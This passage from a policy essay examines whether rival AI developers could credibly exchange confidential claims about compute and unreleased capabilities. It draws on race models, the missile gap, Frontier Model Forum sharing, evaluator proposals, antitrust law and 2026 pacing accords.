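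But A should expect this lie. B would claim to be weak whether or not it was, so A should ignore the claim. The chance of disaster then returns to 37 per cent, the same as with no exchange. An unverified exchange between bitter rivals would therefore avoid the harm that Armstrong and colleagues warn of, but it would lose the benefit of revealing a wide gap. Less hostile rivals have less to gain by lying, so they could believe more of what they heard.

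Exaggeration is riskier for the liar. In the last row, B pretends to be slightly ahead, A abandons almost all safety to catch up, and B's expected payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.001. B might do better by claiming a lead large enough to make A give up, but A would have good reason to ask for a demonstration. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, too, a leader that exaggerates might persuade a bitter rival to gamble instead of giving up.

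In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares discoveries only with a rival close enough to threaten it, so a laggard three discoveries behind would claim to be only two behind. The leader would understate its own discoveries so that it had to share fewer of them.

False claims do the most damage to the argument for slowing down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that had secretly sped up would still report that it was keeping pace. If its rival could check the report only when the firm deployed its AI model, the rival would discover the speed-up no sooner than it would have without the report. Reports would shorten that delay only if someone could check them before deployment.

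Developers may exaggerate their AI capabilities to attract investors, customers and staff, or understate them to avoid alarming the public and regulators. A confidential exchange removes some of these motives, but not the motive to mislead a rival. Understatement is harder to expose than exaggeration, because no demonstration can rule out a hidden, stronger model.

### The missile gap and other races

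In the best-known case of a country falsely claiming a lead, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give way to Soviet demands. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

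Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that the missile gap was false. Correcting the error didn't stop the race, perhaps because the programmes were already under way or because the United States had other reasons to build.

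The development of the first atomic bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein later said he would "have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Accurate information can also start a race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority. He made it a priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret, and no rival raced to match them.

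These cases fit Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which secrecy is dangerous when the gap between rivals is wide and disclosure is dangerous when it is narrow. But there is only one main example of each combination, and other explanations are possible. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, might have been unable to match its programme even if they had known about it.

There is little direct evidence about AI developers. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies regularly published their results but still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for close rivals. This is a fair objection to the most extreme version of the model, but it doesn't show that competition had no effect, because nobody knows how much the companies would have invested without it. Anthropic has published the share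 of its research compute that went to safety for one week. If several developers published this figure regularly, researchers could see whether it fell after a rival revealed a stronger model.

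## How AI developers could exchange claims: channels, law and proposals

Anthropic's published figures reached its rivals and the public at the same time. Developers also exchange information in private, but so far mainly to warn each other about attacks and dangers.

### What developers already tell each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), whatever they share must fall into one of three categories:

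- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a chemical weapon.

Companies that receive this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't name any.

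A warning about a weakness is much easier to exchange than a claim about computing power. Suppose a company finds a phrase that makes its model ignore safety rules, and tells its rivals. They can test the warning in minutes by trying the phrase on their own models, and the company reveals little about its plans. If the company instead declared that it had 300,000 chips, it would reveal commercially valuable information that its rivals couldn't easily check.

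The third category comes closest to the capability claims at issue here. A company that warned others that its unreleased model could break into secure computers would also reveal how advanced the model was. But the company would be reporting only one dangerous ability, and the agreement doesn't cover chips or training plans.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began cooperating to stop outsiders from copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. All three lose when outsiders do this, so none has much reason to mislead the others about it.

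By mid-September 2026, the same three companies had been discussing AI safety for weeks and were working on an industry body to set standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. The reports mention no figures, and no developers are publicly known to have told each other their total compute, their planned training runs or the full capabilities of their unreleased models.

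### Four possible channels

If the three companies wanted to tell each other how many chips each can use and what share of its research AI leads, they could do it in at least four ways.

| Channel | Who sees the figures | Who could catch a lie | What competitors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | The other companies | Rivals, from satellite images, chip sales and former staff | Everything |
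| Neutral third party | The third party | The third party, if it can ask for records | A total or a warning, and whatever they can work out from it |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working in each company | The evaluators, as far as their access allows | What the evaluators publish or let slip |
| Reports to governments | Officials | Officials, if they can demand documents or test models | Whatever the government publishes |

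#### Direct exchange

Direct exchange gives the figures to the readers who know most about the subject and have most to gain from misusing them. The companies could restrict how they used the figures, as the Forum's members do. Such restrictions work for a list of attack methods because security staff can keep it to themselves. But the figures could help slow a race only if they reached the managers who decide how fast to move. A manager who had read that a rival's training run would end in June would find it hard to disregard that when choosing her own release date.

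#### A neutral third party

A third party could collect the figures and tell the companies only the total. If company A had 300,000 chips, B had 200,000 and C had 400,000, each would learn that the total was 900,000. C could subtract its own chips to find that A and B had 500,000 between them, but it would not know how many each had. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's figure.

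American officials had guidelines for this problem until they withdrew them in 2023. Hospitals could normally exchange figures on prices and wages if a third party collected them and the figures were over three months old. Each published statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. Three AI developers would be too few to meet that test, and A and C would each exceed the limit of a quarter.

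The companies could calculate the total without trusting anyone with the separate figures. A would add a large secret random number to its own figure and pass the sum to B. B would add its figure and pass the new sum to C, which would add its own and return the result to A. A would then subtract the random number and announce the total. But B's figure would stay secret only if A and C didn't share what they knew with each other.

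Neither method reveals a false entry. If B claimed 300,000 chips instead of 200,000, the others would see a total of a million and could not tell whether anyone had lied, or who. A third party with the right to see invoices and cloud contracts could find out, but it would then be acting as an inspector.

A third party could also report only when some condition was met. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disclosure helps when the gap is wide and harms when it is narrow. Reporting only wide gaps wouldn't prevent the harm, because the leader would take silence to mean that the gap was narrow. A warning that at least one company had crossed a dangerous threshold would be safer, since it wouldn't rank the companies. Even so, if only three took part, each company below the threshold would know that it was behind one of the other two.

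#### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the third channel in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed his company to giving outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access.

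Evaluators in several companies could rate all the companies' records by one method, which would make the results easier to compare than figures each company calculated its own way. They could also notice if a company had left a stronger model out of its declaration. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have the right to publish bad news, and calls the commitment credible because it is costly.

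The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving evaluators less access than promised, holding some things back to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators' funding is another difficulty. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That gives Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy. The same article points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funds from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

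Evaluators would also have to keep each company's secrets from the others. An expert who spent six months at OpenAI and then moved to Google could give away a great deal without meaning to. Separate teams for each company would reduce the risk but make it harder to ensure that they all applied the same method.

#### Reports to governments

Developers already have to make some declarations of this kind to governments. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it has used, or will use, more than $10^{25}$ operations to train a general-purpose model. It must also keep a record of the compute used and provide it on request. The Commission can demand access to the model. It can also fine a developer that supplies false information up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

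The Commission has to protect trade secrets, but the Act provides for a public list of the most powerful models. A competitor learns very little from such a list. The example training run in the section on compute took $3.1\times10^{26}$ operations, or 31 times the threshold, but its model would be listed in the same way as one whose training had only just crossed the threshold.

California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a confidential declaration about unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The AI law forbids materially false statements about such risks but provides for no inspections, so the state depends largely on whistleblowers, whom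 the law protects. New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents from January 2027.

Officials may also receive a document that says little. Mowshowitz thinks it would be hard to set requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He claims Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California and kept another as its real policy.

These laws do little to reassure rivals. California, for example, doesn't tell OpenAI what Anthropic has filed. To ease competitive pressure, officials would have to share some conclusion with rivals, as the IAEA does when it reports that a country's nuclear material is still in peaceful use. The Forum warns against letting voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then tell each other less.

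### How an exchange could break antitrust law

The United States and Russia needed a legal agreement before they could exchange nuclear secrets. AI companies face a different legal obstacle, the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

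Exchanging claims could get developers into trouble as follows.

1. A developer that slows down on its own does not break the Act, because there is no agreement.
2. If two developers agree to slow down, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, and so as automatically illegal.
3. If they only exchange figures on their capacity and plans, a court would normally apply the rule of reason and ask whether the exchange led them to compete less.
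4. If both slow down after the exchange, a court could treat the exchange as evidence that they had secretly agreed to do so.

The third step matters most for declarations. Suppose a company plans to release a model in March because it expects a rival to release one in April. If it then learns that the rival won't be ready until September, it may wait until August. The delay gives the company five more months for safety tests but also makes customers wait that long for a better product. Antitrust law would therefore count as harm the main benefit claimed for an exchange, which is that companies would stop rushing to beat rivals who were not close.

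Two Supreme Court cases suggest which exchanges between competitors are legal. In the 1910s, hardwood companies sent their trade association detailed reports on their sales, stocks and production, and received each other's in return. The association also urged them not to produce too much. The court ruled in 1921 that this was illegal. Four years later, it allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and past sales through an association whose summaries did not identify individual companies. Exchanging old totals is therefore legally safer than exchanging each company's plans. But compute figures lose much of their value to a rival within months, so developers would need to exchange them quickly.

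Using a third party would not remove the antitrust problem. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two recent appeal court rulings on price-setting software both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. A body that collected chip counts would also pool such data, though not to set prices. Mayer Brown adds that European officials can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement between the companies. An American exemption would therefore not be enough for companies that also sell in Europe.

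A safety motive may not be a defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. Holland & Knight cites that ruling and advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company set its own timetable.

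#### What the law already allows

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If companies tell the authorities about their project beforehand and later lose an antitrust case, the act also limits damages to the actual loss rather than the usual three times that amount. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20, for example, the companies would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The act does not cover exchanges of sales or marketing information that a joint project doesn't need, and two companies that only swapped compute figures might not have a joint project.

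Companies can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't prevent customers from suing. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Officials began consulting on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by that summer.

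Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, proposes that Congress create safe harbours, or that officials say they will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* still carried a debate over whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

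### Why Anthropic wanted a waiver and OpenAI did not

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allowed. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some ways of coordinating the pace of development would need government support, and mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, then revealed that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, and said the three companies didn't need one to work together on safety.

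Both could be right, because they seem to be talking about different things. Companies probably don't need a waiver to share ways to test a model for dangerous abilities, but agreeing without one to cap the compute used to train it would be much riskier. Exchanging compute figures without agreeing to a cap falls somewhere in between, and neither company has said publicly whether it thinks that would need a waiver.

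That September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) notes the claim that a slowdown could harm people who pay for these services.

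A lawsuit over public statements doesn't prove that an agreement existed, but the case points to a difference between companies and states. If companies exchanged declarations in confidence, a court could order them to give the documents to the people suing them, so their lawyers would have to assume that a judge might one day read every figure. Two governments that exchange warhead totals don't face that risk.

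### What the pacing proposals provide

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to give developers or governments a way to control the speed of AI development. None would create an exchange of declarations between rivals, though some would need one, or something like it, to work.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed that July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement did not specify the tools, so they could include declarations. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. He also thought the statement helped establish common knowledge,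 meaning that each company now knows that its rivals' leading researchers are worried too, and knows that its rivals know this. However, signing required very little sacrifice, so a company that intended to race could also have let its staff sign.

#### Amodei's essays

The second step of Amodei's plan is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to Holland & Knight, they might limit the compute used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass certain tests before developers continued work on it.

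To show that it had kept to a limit on compute, a company would have to declare how much it had used. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check such promises, so a rival might see only the evaluators' judgement and not the figures. An article in Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a company might accept the evaluators' judgement as sufficient verification.

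By November Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Another would require developers to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, explains that developers would give the sensitive parts to evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing them. This would be a confidential declaration about unreleased models, but made to an inspector or a government rather than to a rival.

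Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This declaration is unverified, since rivals can see when Anthropic releases the model but don't know when training would otherwise have started. An evaluator who had seen the original schedule could confirm the delay. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that, at the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their own decisions to hold back models that fell short of their safety standards.

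#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

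The information therefore goes to each company's own board, not to its rivals. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method, so the companies' audits might not be comparable. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They could use those meetings to agree on how to count chips or rate research automation, which they would have to do before any exchange of figures could be useful.

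Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. It will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due by the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement on 4 October.

#### The United States and China

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. Like the warnings of missile launches under the 1988 agreement, reports of AI incidents would cover particular events. They would not reveal how much compute either country has or what its unreleased models can do.

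Amodei's own plan for China goes further. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes its four levels, rising from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the SALT missile agreements. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles but can't show whether a data centre is training a new model.

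This objection is strong against a limit on the rate of self-improvement, which even developers have no standard way to measure, but weaker for chips. The SALT II data base could be a modest precedent, because the two governments used it to agree on what they were counting.

### Objections to any coordination

Some critics think the companies want to coordinate for their own benefit. Smaller technology companies, lawmakers and regulators have questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would hurt new companies most, because only large, established ones could afford to comply.

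The danger is greatest if the leading companies set the safety standards. AI Central notes that a company that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release also influences whether a competitor can release its model. Exchanging figures would give the leading companies less power than that, but they could still use the figures to see who was catching up, while a small developer outside the group saw nothing. Admitting any developer willing to declare its own figures, and publishing the totals, would partly answer this objection. Wider membership would also make the exchange more useful, since a leader that knows its two main rivals' plans may still race against a third company outside the group.

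Trump administration officials object to both the exemption and the slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said at the signing of the accord that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

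Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the blogger Alberto, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back and exclude it from AI governance.

Exchanging figures doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, so officials who reject a slowdown could in principle accept an exchange. They might want one if they thought it would show that America was ahead. But the companies have asked for a waiver to agree on limits, and officials have responded only to that request. A developer that wants its rivals to know how much compute it has can publish the figure without anyone's permission. Its lawyers would probably tell it to choose the figure independently and not to add that it hoped the others would slow down.
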